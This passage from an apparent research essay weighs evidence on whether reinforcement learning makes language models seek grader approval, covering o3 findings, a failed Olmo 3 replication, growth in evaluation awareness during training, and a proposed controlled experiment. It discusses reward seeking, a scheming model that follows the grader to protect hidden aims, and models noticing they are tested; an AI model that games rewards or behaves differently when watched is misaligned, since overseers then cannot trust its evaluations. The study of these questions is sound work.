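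These results fit the critics' reply to Turner better than a general claim that reward never becomes a goal. They don't show what kind of goal the models have, because a schemer protecting its long-term aims would also follow the grader. They also don't test whether varied training was the cause. All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

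vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on another model, Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference for the grader did not grow.

Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training method many times before their measurements became reliable. Reinforcement learning does seem to affect how Olmo models reason about being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes earlier work in which about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-weight Olmo model mentioned that it might be under evaluation. But a model can recognize a test without being motivated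 by the grader's approval.

Selection would favor reward-seeking in either o3 or Olmo if it earned more reward. Whether it becomes common also depends on how often the base model samples it, how varied the training tasks are, how well the habit transfers, and how long training lasts. The o3 and Olmo runs may differ in all of these, so their results don't contradict each other, but they also don't show which factor matters. A more direct test would be to train several copies of one small model, changing only the number of environments.
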